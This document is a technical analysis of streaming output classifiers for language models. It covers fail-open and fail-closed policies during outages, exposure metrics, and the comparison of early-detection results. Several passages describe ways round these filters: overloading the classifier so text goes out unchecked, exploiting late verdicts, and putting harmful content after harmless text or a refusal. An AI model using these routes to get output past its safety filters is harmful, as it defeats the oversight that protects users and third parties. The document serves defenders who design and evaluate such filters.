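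When calls fail because the classifier is overloaded, retries make the problem worse. If every call times out and the service retries each one once, the classifier receives twice the load. Operators can make the service wait longer before each new attempt and limit the share of calls that may be retries.

When a filter that keeps state fails, its replacement can't always take over that state. Frost has not built a way to transfer state from the Python filter to the TypeScript one, so the replacement rereads the saved text. With a release marker, text the service has already cleared stays cleared during the rereading, and the user sees only a pause.

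A timed-out call may still return a verdict after the retry has finished. If the late verdict is a flag, the cautious choice is to stop the answer even if the retry cleared the chunk. Otherwise, an attacker who can slow the classifier down gets a second chance to have each chunk cleared.

### Who pays for a missing verdict?

Once the retries run out, the service can either release the text unchecked (fail open) or withhold it (fail closed). In the first section's example, one answer in a hundred is harmful. At the classifier error rates given there, failing open during an outage that covers 10,000 answers releases about 70 harmful answers that the classifier would have stopped. Failing closed withholds all 9,900 safe answers, about 9,400 of which the classifier would have let through.

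The two policies harm different people. Failing closed withholds answers from ordinary users, and the operator may lose some of those users. Failing open can hurt the person reading, but for something like weapon instructions the victims are likely to be people who never used the service. The operator can't choose between the policies on counts alone, since 70 rude replies do far less harm than 70 sets of weapon instructions.

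An attacker might also cause an outage deliberately, by flooding the service with long requests to overload the classifier, then asking for harmful material while text is going out unchecked. *Streaming and flow control*, a guide from the software company Akka, makes a similar case for failing closed, because a check that fails open stops working under heavy load, when it matters most. In Akka's product, an error or timeout in a required production check stops the output. But if every required check fails closed, the same attacker can shut down the service for everyone else, so limits on requests per user are useful under either policy.

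### What services do

Azure fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response has the status code for success, and an error object in the `content_filter_results` field indicates that the contents were not filtered. Azure's default policy of checking before release therefore applies only while the filter is working.

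Microsoft advises developers to check for that error. Its example uses an answer that isn't streamed, so the application can inspect it before showing anything. A developer who streams answers and wants to fail closed would have to hold the text on their own server until the filter's results arrive.

An application could easily miss the error, as one public report shows. In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, henry_coding101 (2025) describes a blocklist for a Cantonese term for self-harm. The list blocked a request containing the term, but when the model used the term in an answer, the whole answer came back with the message "The contents are not filtered" and the ordinary finish reason "stop".

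This answer happened to be harmless, because the model had mistaken the term for a word meaning to clap one's hands. More troubling, the error appeared in a field called `content_filter_result`, while `content_filter_results`, the plural name in Microsoft's documentation, was empty. A program that followed the documentation exactly would have found no error. The replies in the thread contain only general guesses about the cause, and one report isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

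Google treats an outage of Model Armor, its service for screening requests and responses, differently from a configuration mistake. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the platform sometimes skips the screening and continues with the request. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide for a testing tool, says this happens when Model Armor is unavailable or unreachable, or has certain internal errors. But if the developer's screening template doesn't exist in the region that handles the request, the request fails. This failure helps developers, who will probably notice the mistake during testing, whereas an outage during normal use produces no such obvious sign.

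Cloudflare's gateway sends text to Llama Guard 3 and lets the operator choose, for each category of harm, whether to block or only flag it. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if the classifier doesn't respond, the gateway blocks the request when at least one category is set to block, but lets it proceed unevaluated when categories are set only to flag.

This is a sensible default, because an operator who only wanted a record of harmful content loses only the record. But the gateway can't determine which category an unscored request belongs to, so if an operator sets even one category to block, such as weapons, every request depends on the classifier, including harmless ones such as a request for a recipe.

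### Failing softly and failing on disagreement

In Assuncao's published hold-then-release design, the safety components fail soft, so a broken classifier would leave the service running. A single database switch controls whether the chat box is available. This switch fails closed, so a database fault would take the whole service offline.

The design also makes every visitor pass a bot test before the first message, which limits automated attacks. The test offers some protection during a classifier outage, as does the switch. But an operator has to notice that the classifier has stopped working before using the switch, and the service may release unchecked answers until then.

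Frost does the opposite in the pattern filter's verification mode, which fails closed if carried state and full rescanning produce different decisions. The program records the rule, the position and the type of mismatch, but not the text, so operators can investigate without keeping users' conversations. They can also return to full rescanning while they look for the fault.

Failing closed causes little disruption here because the two methods should always agree, as they did in every test. A neural classifier on another machine will fail far more often. An operator also couldn't run two neural classifiers and block every disagreement, because they disagree on plenty of harmless text. That policy would block everything either classifier flagged, including each one's false alarms.

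An operator that withholds text because of a failure should send the client a different message from the one it sends for a refusal. Otherwise the application might delete a harmless turn from the conversation history, as Anthropic requires after a real refusal, or count the outage against the user.

A cascade lets a service fail closed with less disruption. If the second classifier is down, the service can withhold whatever the first one flags and release the rest. In *PGuard*'s test on harmless instructions, losing the second stage would raise needless interruptions from about one answer in 1,800 to one in 465, but the service would miss no additional harm.

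## How much harmful text is shown before a response is stopped?

A service can withhold text when its classifier fails, but a working classifier can also let harmful text through before it stops an answer. The harmful text that reaches the user in that time is the exposure. It starts at the onset, which Lenin and colleagues define as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe under the policy. If the onset falls in token o and the last token sent is z, then

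exposure = max(0, z − o + 1)

In the padlock trace, the harmful instructions begin at token 21, the start of chunk 3. Exposure counts only the tokens sent from that point on. A service that releases text before checking it has sent 32 tokens when the flag arrives, so the exposure is 12 tokens. A service that checks first has sent 20, so the exposure is zero.

### Lag, misses and hindsight

When a service releases text first, the exposure depends on where in a chunk the harm begins. If it begins with the first token, the whole chunk of c tokens has to fill before the scorer reads it, and the model writes another g × s tokens during the call. Even if that check catches the harm, the user can receive about

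c + g × s

tokens of it. If the harm begins with the chunk's last token, the figure falls to 1 + g × s. The table gives both for a model writing 80 tokens a second. Its first row uses 9.5 ms, the slowest decision time that Kavumba and colleagues measured for classifiers that score every token.

| Chunk size | Call time | Exposure if harm begins at the chunk's end | Exposure if harm begins at the chunk's start |
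|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 9.5 ms | 2 tokens | 2 tokens |
| 10 tokens | 36 ms | 4 tokens | 13 tokens |
| 50 tokens | 36 ms | 4 tokens | 53 tokens |
| 200 tokens | 36 ms | 4 tokens | 203 tokens |
| 200 tokens | 1 s | 81 tokens | 280 tokens |

These figures assume that the scorer keeps pace and that the stop signal takes no time to arrive.

Checking before release removes this lag, but users still see any harmful chunks that the classifier misses. Under either policy, each missed chunk exposes the user to as many as c more tokens. For example, if a service checked every chunk before release and SentGuard cleared two ten-token chunks of harmful instructions before flagging the third, the user would see 20 tokens of instructions.

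Some text looks harmful only in light of what follows, like the two tools named in chunk 2 of the padlock answer. Whether showing that chunk to the user counts as exposure depends on where the labeller puts the onset. Under check before release, the exposure is zero tokens if the onset is at token 21 and ten tokens if it is at token 11. Labellers disagree often enough that Lenin and colleagues left responses out of training when their two judges disagreed.

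Tokens also differ in how much harm they do. Ten tokens might contain a complete password, or only the first half of an instruction that is useless without the rest.

### What the early-detection results measure

Developers of streaming classifiers usually report how early they catch harmful answers. Four prominent results all sound similar:

| Classifier | Result | Responses counted |
|---|---|---|
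| Streaming Content Monitor | reads 18% of tokens on average | probably harmful ones only |
| SentGuard | flags 90.5% within two sentences | all unsafe responses |
| StreamGuard | flags 92.6% on time | all 813 unsafe responses in one test set |
| PGuard | flags 86.3% within the first tenth | only unsafe responses that it detects |

Li and colleagues report that the Streaming Content Monitor reaches an F1 above 0.95 after reading an average of 18% of a response's tokens. That average must exclude harmless responses, because the monitor has to read them to the end before passing them, and they make up 56% of the responses in FineHarm, the paper's data set.

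Harmful responses in FineHarm average 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. About a third of the words in these responses are labeled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. If a service releases text before checking it, the user could have seen about 25 words labeled harmful by the time the monitor stops a typical response.

Yu and colleagues count sentences instead. Their 90.5% is the plain average of results on five test sets, which range from 83.5% on BeaverTails to 98.3% on Safe-RLHF. Responses that SentGuard never flags count against this figure. SentGuard's "sentences" are short, so two of them come to about 20 tokens.

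SentGuard also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point, averaged over the five sets. On Safe-RLHF, where it caught harm earliest, it flagged 15.20% of safe responses, its highest rate.

Much of SentGuard's early detection comes from training on unfinished responses. A version trained only on complete responses caught 61.3% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest within two sentences, compared with 88.7% for the full version.

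StreamGuard, a classifier by Kavumba and colleagues, forecasts how harmful the completed answer will be. They tested it on a dataset from the Qwen team in which annotators marked the sentence where each response becomes unsafe. A flag counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence.

| Classifier (eight billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
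| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

In 91% of these responses, the marked sentence is the first one. Even when a flag counts as on time, the user may already have received nearly the whole harmful sentence. A flag that comes well before the harm can also count as on time, because early flags are not penalized.

In *PGuard*, Alibaba's researchers replayed the risk scores for every token and recorded where each response's score first crossed the threshold. Of the unsafe responses that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length and 92.3% within the first fifth. These percentages exclude the unsafe responses it missed. For example, a classifier that caught 80% of unsafe responses, and flagged 86.3% of those within the first tenth, would have flagged only 69% of all unsafe responses by that point.

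### Why these figures can't be ranked

The length of the test responses can change the percentage of tokens a classifier needs, even when it stops at about the same token. On BeaverTails, SentGuard needed 26.69% of a response's tokens and saved 64 tokens on average, which implies responses of about 87 tokens and a stop near token 23. On WildGuardTest, it needed only 4.67% and saved 451 tokens, which implies responses of about 473 tokens and a stop near token 22.

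These estimates are rough because they combine averages, but they suggest that SentGuard stops at nearly the same point in both sets. By PGuard's measure, that point is within the first tenth on WildGuardTest but well outside it on BeaverTails.

False alarm rates are also hard to compare, even when the classifier and the name of the test are the same. For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on XSTest, Yu and colleagues report 3.80%, Kavumba and colleagues 4.6%, and Alibaba's researchers 0.76%. Yu and colleagues give the classifier each response one sentence at a time, while Kavumba and colleagues give it one token at a time, which may explain the small difference between their figures. Alibaba's much lower figure probably comes from a different set of responses.

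More seriously, none of the four results measures exposure. Three count from the start of the response, and StreamGuard's counts from the end of a sentence. A useless classifier that flagged every response at its first token would still get the best possible early-detection figure on all four measures.

Reporting false alarms alongside early detection exposes a classifier that flags every response immediately. But a classifier can still do well on both measures by judging the user's question instead of the response, if most harmful responses in the test are harmful from the first token and most safe ones answer ordinary questions.

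### A guard that judged the question

Lenin and colleagues found this in their first version of HaloGuard 2.0. In the training data described earlier, 97.8% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could learn to flag an answer before reading any of it.

Their test used 332 matched pairs, in which one answer becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe.

| Answers that the first version flagged | Share of pairs |
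|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

The guard flagged about 60% of the harmful answers and 46% of the safe ones. If it had flagged the two answers in each pair independently at those rates, it would have flagged only the safe answer in about 61 pairs. This never happened, which suggests that its flags depended mainly on what the two answers share.

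They share some vocabulary as well as the request, so the zero alone doesn't prove that the guard wasn't using the answer. The timing is further evidence that it wasn't. In the harmful answers that the guard flagged, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the onset. In a later, intermediate version, 37.4% of false alarms on the benchmarks came within the first three tokens, before the answer had much content.

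The first version of the guard flagged roughly 60% of harmful answers, typically 40 tokens early. It would usually stop these answers before any harm reached the user, even on a service that releases each ten-token chunk before checking it, so its exposure on them would look excellent. The other 40% would reach the user in full, and the guard would also stop many safe answers to the same requests. Exposure is therefore meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate on safe answers to similar questions.

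The other classifiers may rely less on the request. SentGuard is instructed to judge the response, not the request. On StreamSafe, which includes safe and unsafe responses to similar requests, its false alarm rate works out to about 4.8%, which is too low for a classifier that judges only the request.

SentGuard could still rely partly on whether the answer opens with a refusal, which is often clear from the first few words. To tell whether it detects the harm itself, Yu and colleagues would have to test it on pairs in which both answers begin helpfully and only one becomes harmful.

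### Teaching the guard to read the answer

Lenin and colleagues first tried relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe and training the guard on them without adding matching unsafe responses. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall, the share of harmful responses caught, by 17 percentage points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe.

They then tried pairs in which different models had written the safe and unsafe answers. Accuracy on the matched-pair test rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on six benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise which model wrote an answer. A high score on matched pairs can therefore be misleading if the safe and unsafe answers differ in style.

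The final corrective set has 106,043 responses and follows stricter rules. The same model writes both answers in a pair, using similar vocabulary and length, and a separate judge checks both labels. About half of the harmful answers start with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The generator writes the safe and harmful parts separately, so it is known exactly where the harmful text begins.

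Training on this set alone made the guard take answers into account, but also made its scores harder to separate with a single threshold. In an earlier round, the corrected guard had an average F1 of 69.1, below the original's 72.8. Lenin and colleagues therefore released a model that averages the weights of the original and corrected guards. Its F1 was 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912.

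Some of this gain may be specific to the six benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues used the guard's errors on those benchmarks as starting points for the corrective data. They removed copies and near-copies of the test responses, but the new training text still targeted known mistakes on the test. Their check on held-out halves of the data covers only the choice of thresholds, so it can't rule out a benchmark-specific gain.

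### What the guard still misses

Averaging the weights also reduced the guard's ability to catch harm that begins partway through a response. In an earlier round, Lenin and colleagues measured what they call onset recall, apparently the share of such harm that the guard catches. It was 47.6% for an equal average and 72.6% for the corrected model alone, although the corrected model's F1 was 4.7 points lower. An operator who cares most about catching this kind of harm might therefore prefer weights closer to the corrected model's.

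Across the six benchmarks, the released guard missed 19.5% of harmful responses, compared with 30.2% for the original. On WildGuardTest, the correction reduced false alarms from 14.1% to 4.9%, but misses rose from 28.7% to 30.1%.

Misses can matter far more than lag. Suppose each harmful answer contains 400 harmful tokens, and a classifier catches 80.5% of these answers at the first check after the onset and misses the rest completely. With ten-token chunks and release before check, the average exposure is at most

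0.805 × 13 + 0.195 × 400 ≈ 88 tokens

The missed answers account for 78 of the 88 tokens, so checking before release would save only the other ten. If the flag can lag by 1,000 characters, as in Azure's asynchronous mode, the delay could add about 185 tokens to the average instead of ten. Operators with short chunks therefore gain most from reducing misses, while holding text back helps more when chunks are long.

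However, an average does not show how this exposure is distributed. When the classifier catches an answer, checking text before releasing it can mean that the user sees no instructions instead of the first 13 tokens.

### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

Frequent checks can reduce exposure, but they also raise more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a safe answer with probability q, independently of the others, then n checks flag it with probability

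1 − (1 − q)^n

If each check has a 0.1% chance (q) of wrongly flagging a safe answer, 100 checks flag 9.5% of safe answers and 1,000 checks flag 63%. For 100 checks to flag only 1% of safe answers, each check could be wrong only about once in 10,000 times.

In practice, successive checks tend to make errors on the same answers. If every check wrongly flagged the same few answers, 100 checks would flag only 0.1% of safe answers, the same as one check. The real rate is between the two extremes, so operators can't calculate it from the error rate of a single check. They can measure it reliably by replaying complete safe answers at the intended chunk size and counting how many the classifier flags at any point. The sample should include long answers, because they go through the most checks.

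The count depends on treating each flag as final. HaloGuard 2.0 latches its verdict, so once its rule fires, the response stays marked unsafe whatever follows. For example, if an answer quotes a scam email before explaining how to recognise one, and the quotation triggers a flag, the explanation cannot reverse it.

On a live stream, a flag that stops the model is final, because the model never writes the explanation that might have shown the answer was safe. A service that holds text back could let the model write another chunk and score the answer again before deciding whether to stop it. Some safe answers would then get through, but the user would see a pause, and when the flag was right, the operator would have paid for extra text that is discarded.

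### Waiting for several high scores

Requiring several high scores in a row, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does, reduces these false alarms. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false high score, requiring two in a row would lower the chance of a false alarm over 100 tokens from 9.5% to about 0.01%. The real improvement is smaller because a misleading phrase often raises the scores of several neighbouring tokens.

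Running averages make *PGuard*'s scores steadier, which may have the same drawback. If its mistaken scores are as steady as its correct ones, a rule requiring several high scores would filter out few of its false alarms.

Requiring d high scores also delays the flag by d − 1 tokens. Suppose d is 3 and the harm begins at token 50. Tokens 50 and 51 get high scores, but the flag comes only at token 52. A service that releases each token as soon as it passes the rule would already have sent two harmful tokens.

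To prevent this, the service must hold back d − 1 further tokens, so that it sends token 50 only after scoring token 52. At 80 tokens a second, this adds 25 ms. If the classifier scores only every tenth token, the third high score comes 20 tokens after the first, and the added delay is 250 ms. With one score per chunk, the service must hold back d − 1 further chunks.

Most harmless text doesn't need the full delay. A low score ends the run, so the service can immediately release everything up to that token. Only text with a recent high score has to wait.

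The Streaming Content Monitor needs a different approach because it counts harmful tokens anywhere in the answer. If it stops the response at the tenth harmful token, the first may be dozens of words earlier, with harmless words in between, so holding back a fixed number of tokens does not guarantee that all ten are still in the buffer.

Rules that need several scores also fail on very short answers. A one-word "yes" can be harmful if the user has asked whether a dangerous dose is enough. HaloGuard 2.0's multilingual version requires three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens. The English version can, because it needs only one score of 0.975.

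### Forecasting harm before it appears

StreamGuard's forecasts offer another way to reduce exposure, because a classifier that predicts harm can flag an answer before the onset. On a service that releases text first, a warning that comes w tokens early reduces the maximum exposure to

max(0, c + g × s − w)

With ten-token chunks and 36 ms calls, a warning would have to be based on text ending about 13 tokens before the onset to prevent all exposure. If the service checks each chunk before releasing it, an onset detector can also prevent all exposure, without forecasting, as long as it catches the harmful chunk. Forecasting would then help mainly with text that looks harmful only in hindsight, such as the list of tools in the padlock answer.

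In Kavumba and colleagues' results, StreamGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes from missing fewer harmful responses. It missed 3.0 percentage points fewer, flagging 2.7 points more on time and 0.3 points more late. Among the responses that each classifier detected, the share flagged on time was almost the same, at 97.4% for StreamGuard and 97.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The results therefore don't show that forecasting gives earlier warnings.

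The two classifiers also use different base models and training data, so the gain may not come from forecasting. The marked sentence comes first in 91% of the 813 responses, so only about 73 can be used to test whether a classifier predicts harm that begins later.

Kavumba and colleagues' own variations are more informative because they keep the base model the same. Two of them use the highest or lowest score among the 16 continuations instead of the average. In the earlier example, where four continuations scored 1 and twelve scored 0, the target would change from 0.25 to 1 using the highest score, or to 0 using the lowest.

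| Training target | On time | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 4.1% |

A more pessimistic forecast catches more harm in time but interrupts more safe answers. Using the average is a reasonable compromise, because the lowest score avoids few false alarms and causes many more flags to come late or not at all.

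The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only Llama 3 8B, the classifier flagged 93.8% of harmful responses in time and wrongly flagged 5.2% of XSTest's safe ones. With only Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. The classifier would overestimate the risk if an operator's own model refused where those models complied, and could underestimate it if a jailbreak made the operator's model unusually compliant.

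An onset detector doesn't depend on such predictions, but someone has to decide where the harm begins. Forecasting avoids that decision, and its labels can be reused for classifiers that split text into tokens differently. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on reused labels missed 3.5% of the harmful responses and flagged another 4.2% late.

### Harm that appears late

People trying to evade a classifier have a reason to delay the harmful part of an answer. Lenin and colleagues report that an earlier version of their guard could miss harmful content when harmless text or a refusal came before it. They responded by training it on answers that refuse and then comply, and by scoring both the beginning and the end of long answers. They also attack the guard every week to find new weaknesses.

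Results on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial requests, suggest that late detection isn't limited to one classifier. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 92.0% of unsafe responses within two sentences on Safe-RLHF but only 52.8% on WildGuardTest. Among the unsafe responses it eventually flagged, the first flag came, on average, at sentence 1.5 on Safe-RLHF and sentence 13 on WildGuardTest.

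A flag can come late because the harm began late or because the classifier recognised it late. SentGuard's results suggest that late recognition explains many of these late flags, since it flagged 88.7% of the same responses within two sentences while raising false alarms on only 4.5% of the safe ones. But SentGuard may also have recognised that the model was complying with the request before any harmful text appeared. Without knowing where the harmful text begins in each response, we can't separate the two explanations or tell how much of it a user would have received.

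Buffering alone doesn't solve this problem. If the classifier recognises the harm ten sentences after it begins, a service that holds back one sentence has already released most of the harmful text. Holding the whole answer would prevent that exposure if the classifier eventually flagged it, but the 5.6% of WildGuardTest's unsafe responses that SentGuard hadn't flagged after six sentences might still reach the user in full.
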